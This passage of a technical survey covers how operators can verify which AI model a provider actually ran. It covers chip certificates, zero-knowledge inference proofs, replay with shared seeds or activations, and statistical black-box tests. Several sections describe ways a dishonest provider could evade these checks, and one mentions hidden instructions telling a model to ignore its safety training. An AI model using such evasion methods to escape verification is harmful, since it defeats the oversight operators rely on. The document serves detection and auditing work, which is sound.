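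Baker and colleagues consider certificates of this kind for international agreements on AI, where one country would have to convince a rival. A chip could sign a statement that a given model produced a given output from a given input, and they report that a limited version already exists as open-source software. A provider could still hide an unwelcome answer by deleting the certificate for it. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose chips that always start with approved system software, which would create a certificate for every task and record any gap. A plant has a simpler defence, since it knows which requests it sent and can reject any answer without a certificate.

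The certificates are only as reliable as the chip. Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be inadequate against a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies, and warn that some flaws could be fixed only by replacing the chips. Few plant operators face an opponent that powerful, but an operator that distrusts the owner of the servers needs evidence that remains valid even if the owner has opened the machine.

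## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced an output

The plant can trust a proof of inference even if the provider has opened every server it owns, because the plant checks the proof's mathematics and doesn't rely on the processor that produced it. The provider publishes a commitment to a model and sends a proof with each answer. The proof supports only the statement that the committed model gives this output for this input. In the room example, the statement could be that the committed model, whose weight is k = 0.7, turns x = 2 into u = −1.4.

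*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the statement to be proved as f(x) − y = 0, where f is the model with its weights, x is the input and y is the output. The plant knows x and y, and only the provider needs to know the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same method can prove a model's score on a test.

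Language models need an addition to the statement because they usually choose words partly at random. A provider that picked its own random numbers could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked. *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), prevents this by deriving the random numbers from the customer's nonce. A controller with no randomness and no memory needs a nonce less. If the committed model turned x = 2 into −1.4 yesterday, it will do the same today, and the old proof cannot be used for any other reading.

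### Four properties of a proof

Completeness means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a provider has only a negligible chance of making a false statement pass. Solberg calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, or about one in 10³¹.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The answers alone give away a model as simple as the room's, but a large model's answers reveal far less about its weights, so zero-knowledge proofs help a provider keep those weights secret. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. A plant that requested a proof every five minutes would reach that number in ten weeks.

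A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation and much quicker to check. FlashProve, a prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), produces proofs of about 19 megabytes for a model whose 400 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes at four bits each.

### From a model to a proof

The main steps are similar in most systems:

1. The provider rewrites the model as exact whole-number arithmetic. The room's model can count k and x in tenths, so k = 7, x = 20 and u = −140 hundredths.
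2. The provider commits to the weights and publishes the commitment.
3. The provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results.
4. The provider proves that each layer's results follow from the previous layer's results and the committed weights.
5. The plant runs a verifying program on the commitment, its own reading, the command and the proof. It acts on the command only if the program accepts.

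The arithmetic uses a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Every addition or multiplication is followed by dividing by p and keeping only the remainder. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, so it stores −140 as 2,130,706,293. Numbers of this size fit into the 32-bit units that processors handle quickly.

A field that is too small would let a provider cheat. With p = 101, the product 7 × 20 = 140 leaves a remainder of 39, so the commands −1.40 and −0.39 would satisfy the same equation. The proof therefore also has to show that no number exceeds p. This takes care in a large model. Solberg notes that one sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, a quarter of Sable's p.

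### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, and checking a product is easier than calculating it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple method in 1977. Suppose A holds a layer's inputs and B its weights:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- A cheating provider claims a product C with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50).

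The checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7) and A(Br) is (19, 43), but Cr is (20, 43), so the checker catches the error. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), and A(Br) and Cr are both (41, 93) because the two errors in the first row of C cancel out.

This error goes undetected whenever the two entries of r are equal. If each entry is either 0 or 1, that happens half the time, and using 20 independent vectors reduces the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million. If each entry can be any number in Sable's field, a single vector misses the error about once in two billion tries. The provider must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel.

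The check saves no work for matrices this small, since it takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes eight. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, computing the product by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

The plant still can't use Freivalds' check directly, because it doesn't have the weights in B. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related identity that reduces each side of the equation to one number. The checker picks a random z, multiplies the four entries of the product by 1, z, z² and z³, and adds them up. With z = 2, the correct product gives 19 + 44 + 172 + 400 = 635 and the false one gives 634. The inputs and weights must give the same number. Adding z² times the second row of A to the first row gives (13, 18), and adding z times the second column of B to the first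 column gives (17, 23). Their dot product is 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 = 635.

### Sum-check

A sum-check protocol lets the provider prove that a sum is correct without making the plant add it up. It reduces the claim about the sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point.

The pair (13, 18) lies on the line a(t) = 13 + 5t, at t = 0 and t = 1. The pair (17, 23) lies on b(t) = 17 + 6t. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

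g(t) = 221 + 163t + 30t².

The plant checks that g(0) + g(1) = 221 + 414 = 635. It then picks a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 980. The two lines give a(3) = 28 and b(3) = 35, and 28 × 35 is also 980.

A provider that claimed 634 would have to send a different quadratic, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 634. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random t almost certainly exposes the false one. The provider normally obtains the "random" choices by hashing everything it has sent so far, which saves the plant from exchanging messages with it. A dishonest provider could then try billions of false proofs in private, looking for a hash that gives a t where the two quadratics agree. To guard against this, real systems choose t from a much larger field than the one that holds the data.

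The plant still needs a(3) and b(3). The value b(3) is a combination of weights, and the provider proves it against the commitment. The value a(3) is a combination of the layer's inputs, which were the previous layer's outputs, so the provider proves that claim next. The provider continues back through the model in this way until the claims are about the original reading, which the plant knows. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds because each round halves the number of terms.

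### Why softmax is expensive

Neural networks also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. Softmax, which language models use to set the attention weight of each earlier word, takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Even the matrix steps need rounding, which involves comparing numbers, and comparison is awkward in a finite field because its numbers have no natural order.

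Sometimes the provider can supply a result that is easy to check, as Wang does for integer square roots. To show that the square root of 150 rounds down to 12, the provider proves that 12² is at most 150 and 13² is greater than 150. For exponentials, systems generally use a lookup table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The number of lookups grows quickly because softmax compares each word with all the earlier ones. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, breaks down the proving time for four models with one to two billion weights. At 512 tokens, softmax took 56–64% of that time, while the layers that only multiply by weights took four to six seconds in total.

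Using fewer bits per weight therefore doesn't shorten proving time much. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that input length affected proving time far more than weight precision did. A controller that reads 50 measurements and has no softmax avoids most of this proving time, and researchers have already built proofs for small flight and power-grid controllers.

### What an update changes

Suppose the provider changes the weight k from 0.7 to 1.0. The model still multiplies one reading by one weight, so the sequence of operations, called the circuit, stays the same. The update changes the commitment but not the verifying program, so the plant can take the new commitment from a signed manifest and apply its usual acceptance rule without changing its software.

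If the new version also uses the outdoor temperature, the circuit changes as well. In the general scheme that Peng and colleagues describe, a key-generation step turns the circuit into a proving key for the provider and a verifying key for the plant, so a new circuit needs a new verifying key. If the provider writes the weights into the circuit as constants, which is unnecessary, every new version needs a new key.

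Proof systems differ in how much work a new circuit causes:

| Proof system | New weights only | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | New commitment | New verifying key, after another trusted setup |
| PLONK and its relatives | New commitment | New verifying key, which anyone can derive from an existing setup |
| Sum-check with hash-based commitments, as in Sable | New commitment | New description of the layers, without a trusted setup |
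| Proof of a general-purpose virtual machine | New commitment | New program hash, with the same verifying key |

In a trusted setup, the participants generate secret numbers, use them to make the keys and then delete them. Anyone who kept all the secrets could forge proofs. PLONK requires only one setup, while Groth16 requires a new one for every circuit, which would be a serious burden for a provider that changes its architecture often.

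The systems in the last two rows don't strictly need a new key. One Sable verifier checks proofs for three Qwen models, including one that sends each token through only some of its weights. But a future model might use an operation that the verifier doesn't support, and the plant would then need new software. A virtual machine can run any program, so its verifying key can stay fixed permanently, but proving every instruction of a large neural network is much slower than using a proof system designed for matrices.

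The choice of proof system also matters over a plant's lifetime, because a large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that Groth16 and the original PLONK rely on. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead.

Committing to new weights also takes the provider some time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion weights. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, and each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes. A provider that retrained its model every night could easily commit to each new version.

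### A registry and a separate verifier

*ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, separates model updates from verification. Programs on a blockchain can't run large models, so they need a way to check outputs computed elsewhere. The draft proposes a registry that gives each model a number and stores a hash of its weights and architecture, a hash of its circuit, a hash of its verifying key, and a code for the proof system. A separate verifier receives the model's number, the output, the proof, and a commitment to the input. It looks up the model in the registry and rejects the output if anything doesn't match.

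The model's owner can replace the registered values without changing the verifier or the programs that use it. A plant that stored only the model's number would in effect be pinning a signer, because it would accept whatever the model's owner registered next. Aryaethn warns about this and advises users to pin a version by also storing the hashes. The draft lets each registry decide whether an updated model keeps its number or gets a new one, as long as the registry documents its choice.

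An update can also make the verifier reject a command that has an honest proof. This happens if the provider calculates the command with the old version and the registry changes before the plant checks it. A plant could avoid this by accepting both versions for a few steps. The draft's sample code is not yet reliable because its proof-checking function is a placeholder that accepts every proof.

### What proofs cost

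Proofs for language models have become much faster to generate since 2024. Early systems such as zkLLM took minutes for one inference. *ZKTorch* (2025) handled a wide range of models on a single server, but took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focused on the small model GPT-2 and, by Solberg's account, proved it in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved all the tokens of an answer and reached 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2.

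| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Up to 13 billion weights | One GPU | Under 15 minutes per inference | Under 200 kB | A few seconds |
| *ZKTorch* | 2025 | LLaMA-2-7B | One server | About 2,646 s per token | — | — |
| ZK-DeepSeek, from Wang | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | — | Measured for components only | Constant | Constant |
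| DeepProve, from Gailly and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | One machine | 0.34 s and 0.70 s per token | — | 1–3.7 s |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 requests | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 processor threads |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one processor core |

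The rows aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware, but one comparison is fairly close. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times as long per token as FlashProve.

Proving an output still takes far more computing time than running the model. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the normal GPU time, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number version of the model. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A plant that made such a request every five minutes would pay about $6,700 a year for proofs.

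Sable's proof would arrive in time for a five-minute step. Proving would take 92.5 seconds, sending the proof over a ten-megabit connection about 113 seconds, and checking it 19 seconds, for a total of under four minutes. The plant would then be acting on a reading almost four minutes old, so the controller's design would have to account for the delay. FlashProve averages nine seconds per request, but at 110 tokens per second, a full batch of 24 requests takes about 3.7 minutes. If the whole batch finished together, every plant would wait about that long for its proof.

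An operator that can tolerate a few bad commands can act on answers immediately and later demand proofs for a random sample. Suppose the provider diverts one request in 10 to a cheaper model and the operator asks for proof of one answer in 20. The operator has a 76% chance of catching the provider within a day and is almost certain to within a week. The cost falls to about $340 a year. The provider has to send each answer before it knows whether the operator will ask for proof, and it can't later produce a valid proof for an answer that came from the cheaper model.

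The operator also has to check exactly what a system proves. According to Solberg, FlashProve normally checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of an answer by a looser rule, but a provider could still cut the answer short without detection. Sable covers the whole answer, including where the model stops.

Software errors could also break the guarantee. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main properties in the proof assistant Lean, and wrote a reference verifier in Lean to compare with the faster C++ verifier. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

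### The proved model and the served model

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A busy server may change the order depending on how many requests it handles at once, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

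Most proof systems avoid this by proving the output of a whole-number copy of the model, which doesn't always agree with the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg found that Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If disagreements were independent, fewer than one 50-token answer in 1,000 would match throughout. Answers that are easier to predict would match more often, but an honest provider that served the original's answers and tried to prove them with the copy would still fail regularly.

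The simplest solution is to serve the copy. The operator then tests and approves the whole-number model instead of the original. The loss of quality can be small. Whole-number copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For a small controller this is clearly the best choice, and the room's k = 0.7 can be written exactly as seven tenths. Providers of large language models may be less willing, because they would have to give up the fast software they already use.

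Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove floating-point calculations directly in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*. Their method supports 64-bit numbers, and they tested it on standard image and short-text datasets. The method removes the loss of precision, but the provider would still have to fix the order of operations, and large language models usually use numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

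*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third approach, in which the provider runs its normal software, commits to the intermediate results, and later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation are correct within a rounding tolerance. In tests on five models, the system rejected none of 1.85 million honestly calculated matrix blocks. The commitment covers the number formats and hidden prompts as well as the weights, so it identifies nearly everything in a model version.

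Song states that, at the default sampling settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. Song chose the defaults to catch providers that save money by switching or quantising whole models, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has run the full calculation. Sabotage at a plant could take that form, because changing −1.4 to +1.4 may alter only one token.

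### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a few spot checks, which cuts the provider's extra computing time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to the weights and to every intermediate value of the run. The customer then picks a random value in the output layer, and the provider reveals it along with the values and weights that produced it. The customer recalculates the chosen value, randomly picks one of the values that produced it, and repeats the check one layer further back until the checks reach the original input.

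Checking values at random throughout the network worked poorly because differences between two models' calculations typically appeared only in the later layers. A random check in an early layer would therefore often pass. A path from output to input has to cross the layers where the differences are.

The scheme is weaker than a full proof in two ways. The provider reveals some weights and intermediate values with every check, so the scheme isn't zero-knowledge. Its soundness argument also covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model, not one running a quantised copy that behaves almost identically. Anchuri and colleagues say that a provider which edits a language model's output more cleverly would have a good chance of escaping detection. They tried several ways of forging the intermediate values and none worked, but this is weaker evidence than a proof that no method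 can work.

The guarantee is stronger for a model with only two possible outputs, because the provider can cheat only by giving the opposite answer. A model that decides whether a pump runs might therefore suit this scheme better than one that chooses a temperature. Frequent requests also help, because a provider that cheats regularly has to pass many independent checks.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also has the provider commit to the model's intermediate values, but checks only selected layers. For LLaMA2, the method added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and checking took 0.12% of that time without a GPU. This overhead is low enough that a plant could use the method at every step.

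The scheme needs little computation because it leaves most of the model's calculation unchecked. If a provider altered two of a model's 32 layers and the plant checked eight at random, the plant would miss both altered layers 56% of the time. Baser and colleagues improve on random choice by concentrating on the layers they expect to influence the output most, but the chance of detection still depends on how well that choice matches the layers the provider altered. The cryptography prevents the provider from changing the committed values later, but it doesn't show that those values came from running the agreed model. The scheme also needs a trusted setup, so the operator has to trust that whoever carried it out deleted the secrets.

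## Replaying outputs and testing them statistically

An auditor with a copy of the agreed model can check a provider without cryptographic proof by rerunning past requests on trusted hardware and comparing the answers. In the room example, the auditor multiplies x = 2 by −0.7 and checks that the provider also answered −1.4. This check is harder with a large model because even an honest provider may get different answers when it runs the same request twice.

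### Why the same request can get different answers

Rounding makes a model's results depend on the order in which the server adds numbers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attribute changes in that order mainly to the changing load on the server, which changes the size of the batches in which it processes requests. A plant can therefore get a slightly different result because other customers are sending more requests. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's research, most people assume instead that the order varies because a GPU's parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times.

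If two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable, a rounding error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights answered the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, although it always chose the most probable token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models, also with random choice switched off, and never got exactly matching outputs.

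Thinking Machines Lab has released code for deterministic kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix product. Its kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the provider and the auditor use them with the same model, software and type of processor, the auditor can demand identical outputs and treat any difference as a fault. But many providers use several types of GPU or their own software, and then an honest provider's outputs still differ from the auditor's.

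For a controller that returns a number, the auditor can allow a small tolerance. If the auditor accepts any command within 0.01 of its own result, someone who tampers with commands can shift them by at most 0.01 without being noticed on replay. For text, the auditor needs a different measure of closeness.

### Replaying with the same random numbers

Two honest runs can also differ because the model chooses tokens partly at random. Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, removes this source of difference by giving the provider and the auditor the same seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices. It suits a common way of choosing tokens, in which the software gives every candidate a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The check has five steps:

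1. The plant keeps the request, the answer and the seed.
2. The auditor feeds the request and the answer together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
3. The auditor recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
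4. The auditor subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for the expected token. The gap is zero if they are the same token.
5. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each possible command to the room is a single token:

| Command | Score from the trusted copy | Random number from the seed | Total |
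|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| −1.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The trusted copy would pick −1.5. Rounding could explain the gap of 0.1 if the provider returned −1.4, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap of 3.3 if the provider returned −2.0. In honest runs of two models with about eight billion weights each, only about two gaps in 1,000 were 0.25 or larger. The auditor scores each token after the provider's own preceding tokens, so one harmless difference doesn't invalidate the comparison for the rest of the answer.

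More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A dishonest provider therefore has little freedom to change the output undetected. A simpler check, which measures only how probable the answer is under the agreed model, leaves the provider much more freedom. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until the average probability looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantisation.

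The accuracy test compared batches of tokens from honest and altered set-ups. With 300 tokens per batch, a batch from a model quantised to four bits had a larger average gap than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. The method needs this many tokens because even a wrongly configured model often picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. A plant whose commands are five tokens long collects 300 tokens in 60 commands, which takes five hours.

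Smaller changes were harder to detect. Detecting eight-bit quantisation of only the model's working memory of the conversation typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, because those runs already differed so much. Matching the auditor's hardware and software to the provider's solved this. An operator that wants a sensitive replay check therefore has a reason to specify the processor type in the contract.

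### Comparing the model's internal values

The auditor can get more information from each token if the provider also records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor reruns the model on the same text and checks that the resulting activations are close enough to the saved ones.

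*TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy and no false positives in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision. It uses a single threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too coarse to detect small deviations such as quantisation. When they fitted a separate threshold for each case, they could detect four-bit quantisation within a few tokens using the same fingerprints, so the problem seems to be the threshold.

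Their own variant, Activation-DiFR, combines thousands of activations into a few numbers using random weights that both parties know. It needed only two tokens to detect four-bit quantisation as accurately as Token-DiFR, and it needed 25–75% less data than *TOPLOC*. It also works without a shared seed. A provider can't save money by faking the fingerprints, because it would have to run the agreed model to calculate them.

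But activations don't show that the model generated the text. A saboteur could change −1.4 to +1.4 in an answer, run the agreed model on the altered answer and record valid activations. Token-DiFR would find a large gap at the changed sign if the model had given the minus a much higher probability than the plus. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where confidence matters most.

### How many answers to replay

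An auditor rarely needs to replay every answer. Suppose the provider substitutes 1% of answers at random, and the auditor would recognise any substituted answer on replay. Each randomly chosen answer has a 0.99 chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Checking 300 answers therefore gives the auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

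When the share of substituted answers is small, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detecting a substitution is about three divided by that share. If the provider substitutes 10% of answers, 29 checks are enough, but at 0.1% the auditor needs about 3,000. The total number of answers the plant received hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a year of commands as for a month. If the auditor recognises only half of the substituted answers, the number of checks needed doubles.

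More checks also mean more false alarms. If replay wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, an honest provider has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks. A single mismatch is therefore weak grounds for ending a contract, though it does justify replaying more answers.

The calculation applies to a provider that cheats regularly. If a saboteur changes only one command in a year, checking 300 of the 105,120 commands would find it only 0.3% of the time. Replay also happens after the plant has acted, so it can detect a bad command but can't prevent it.

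### Who can replay a closed model

Anyone with suitable hardware can replay the outputs of a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can do it.

A provider can find its own mistakes by replaying its traffic. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random among the leading candidates. Token-DiFR detected the fault in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest number of tokens. Detecting it in another model required a version of the test that concentrated on rare, large gaps. This kind of monitoring might have helped Anthropic find its 2025 compiler bug sooner than the weeks it took, but it does not protect an operator from a provider that wants to cheat.

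If the weights may not leave the provider's premises, an independent auditor could work there. The auditor would first have to compare the hash of the weights with the one in the signed manifest. The requests and answers should come from the plant's records, because a dishonest provider could hand over a clean set. The auditor also needs the seeds and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a standard procedure, which is usually only a few dozen lines of code. They have not tested their method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one draft its answers.

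No seed is needed when random sampling is switched off. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial Llama 3.1 8B services this way, comparing about 500,000 tokens from each with their own copy of the model. Groq's results were close to the full model's, and Silicon Flow's matched the eight-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference for those two.

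A dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for requests with random choice switched off, since few ordinary customers send such requests. A controller has little use for random commands, so a plant can switch random choice off in every request, and the trick wouldn't work against it.

### Tests that need only the returned text

Most customers of closed models do not get the seeds, activations or weights. Researchers have developed several tests that use ordinary answers, sometimes with a little extra information from the provider.

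| Test | What the tester compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | A set of answers with a set from a trusted source | A trusted copy or an earlier set of answers, and repeated requests |
| Rank test | Each answer with about 100 from a trusted copy | The weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Today's token probabilities with earlier ones | A provider that reveals probabilities |
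| Border inputs | Today's answers to finely balanced prompts with earlier ones | Answers only |
| API-TAIL | Each answer with what the claimed model would be likely to write | The weights |

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers hold the same token or character. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source. The test calculates

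difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "on" 80% of the time and "off" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, whereas identical models would give zero on average. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, many times over. If few random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

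With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermarked model's word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern.) Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted a match with either of two common levels of precision. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the services from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, as the paper discloses, passed.

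Different text is not necessarily worse. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the change in accuracy. Formatting can also cause false alarms in the equality test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the equality test flagged one service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

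Their own rank test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then scores all 101 answers by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens each token stands. The tester ranks the answers by score and notes where the service's answer falls. If the service runs the same model, its answers over many prompts should be spread evenly across the ranking, with about 10% in each tenth. Too many answers near one end suggest a different model.

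The test was good at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training. Its power, averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, was between 0.86 and 0.90 against these instructions and between 0.39 and 0.64 against four-bit versions of three models. It was at most 0.13 against eight-bit versions, which need half the memory of the original models, so a provider that secretly substituted one would usually pass.

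### Watching for changes

An operator can record a service's behaviour when approving the model and check later whether that behaviour has changed. It may not need to compare the service with published weights, so this also works for closed models. However, if the provider was already cheating at the time of approval, the operator records the wrong model as the standard.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single-letter prompt "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the test averages them over several requests in each of two periods and compares the averages. In laboratory experiments, it could detect a single additional training step. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared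 with $146 for the equality test.

The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The test found no changes in 19 OpenAI services. The researchers had no independent record to confirm the suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

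Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, revealed probabilities, and a provider can stop revealing them at any time. A later paper by Chauvin and colleagues therefore presents B3IT, which needs only the returned token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more next tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. With random choice switched off, most prompts always produce the same token, but a border input may produce different tokens on different tries. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the prompt produces the same token every time.

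To find border inputs, the tester tries many very short prompts, sends each one three times and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then sends each kept prompt 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. Later checks send five prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to a prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, so checking a single prompt would give many false alarms. The answers would agree by chance on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

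The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 services. They monitored 53 services from an earlier set for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks cost the equivalent of 52 cents a year per service. Border inputs exist partly because servers are nondeterministic, so adopting deterministic kernels would probably remove many of them while making replay easier.

### How API-TAIL allows for honest differences

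Honest providers may use different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add standing instructions. *API-TAIL* is designed to detect occasional answers from another model despite these differences. It assumes that a provider's settings shift all its answers in a similar way, while partial substitution produces a few answers that remain odd after accounting for that shift.

The tester first calculates the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. It adds these up over the answer and compares the total with what the claimed model would produce on average:

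score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An answer with a total surprise of 38, against an expected total of 24 and a standard deviation of 4, scores 3.5. The tester tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the one at which the whole batch's scores sum closest to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

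If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest provider would average about 0.3 such answers in 200, but real settings produce more. So the researchers ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulated honest audits for each, and set the threshold high enough that no configuration would fail more than 5% of the time. Depending on the model and the type of request, the test allows five to eight odd answers out of 200.

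False alarms stayed at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services, of which 17 ran Qwen3.8-27B and nine ran Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers used short answers of at most 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400 with each provider's default settings. To measure power, they mixed in real answers from six other models. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and the median over all 16 was 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

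All three weaker results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The researchers obtained it from two sources, and the results differed greatly:

| Source of the older model | Answers | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider | Short | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Another provider | Long | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| The developer's own platform | Short | 0.42 | 0.71 |
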